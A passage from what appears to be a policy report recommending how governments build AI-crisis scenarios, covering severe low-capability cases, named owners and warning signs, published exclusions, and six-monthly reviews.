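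3. Include a severe case at modest capability. Britain's 2026 scenarios make it easy for an official who expects slow progress to ignore the danger, and the same survey suggests that this would be a mistake. If progress is slow, the median expert still gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2050, compared with 5% if it is rapid. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median was 62% by 2050, and forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, offer a model for rehearsing a severe case that begins with an accident. They ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus generated with AI. The support here is expert judgement, with all the weaknesses described above.

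4. Name an owner and warning signs for each tail scenario. The owner should be a particular official who has to report on it, because Exercise Alice left Britain with 12 actions that belonged to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body is responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis. Warning signs need exact definitions. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising slow forecasts if AI automates more than 50% of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46% for October 2026 counted only short tasks given to its agents, so officials could argue for months about whether the line was near. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that such signs should trigger automatic responses, since AI has passed many milestones without much change in policy. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance who must meet, and within how many days, when a sign appears. This step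 has the best support of the six. Missed warnings in Israel and unfinished work in Britain show the cost of skipping it, and in RAND's simulations regular monitoring removed about three-quarters of the water plan's failures.

5. Publish what was excluded and why. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which the United States and China race for AI before it can automate AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority until then. A reader who thinks the race has already begun can see that judgement and challenge it. Planners should also state the bet that Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe, by listing the futures in which their chosen plan fails. Published reasons clearly make criticism easier, but there is no good evidence that they lead to better decisions. Some details, such as the weak points of a power grid, have to stay secret, and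 an outside reviewer with clearance can check those.

6. Set review dates. Climate scenarios show what happens when reviews are slow. According to Van Vuuren and colleagues, the previous set took from 2015 to 2020 to get from emissions modelling to finished climate runs, so its first few "future" years were already in the past. AI changes much faster, and a review every six months, with an extra one when a warning sign appears, seems a sensible start. Each review should be able to remove a scenario as well as add one. The forecasts that AI has already overtaken are strong evidence for frequent reviews, though nobody has tested six months against any other interval.
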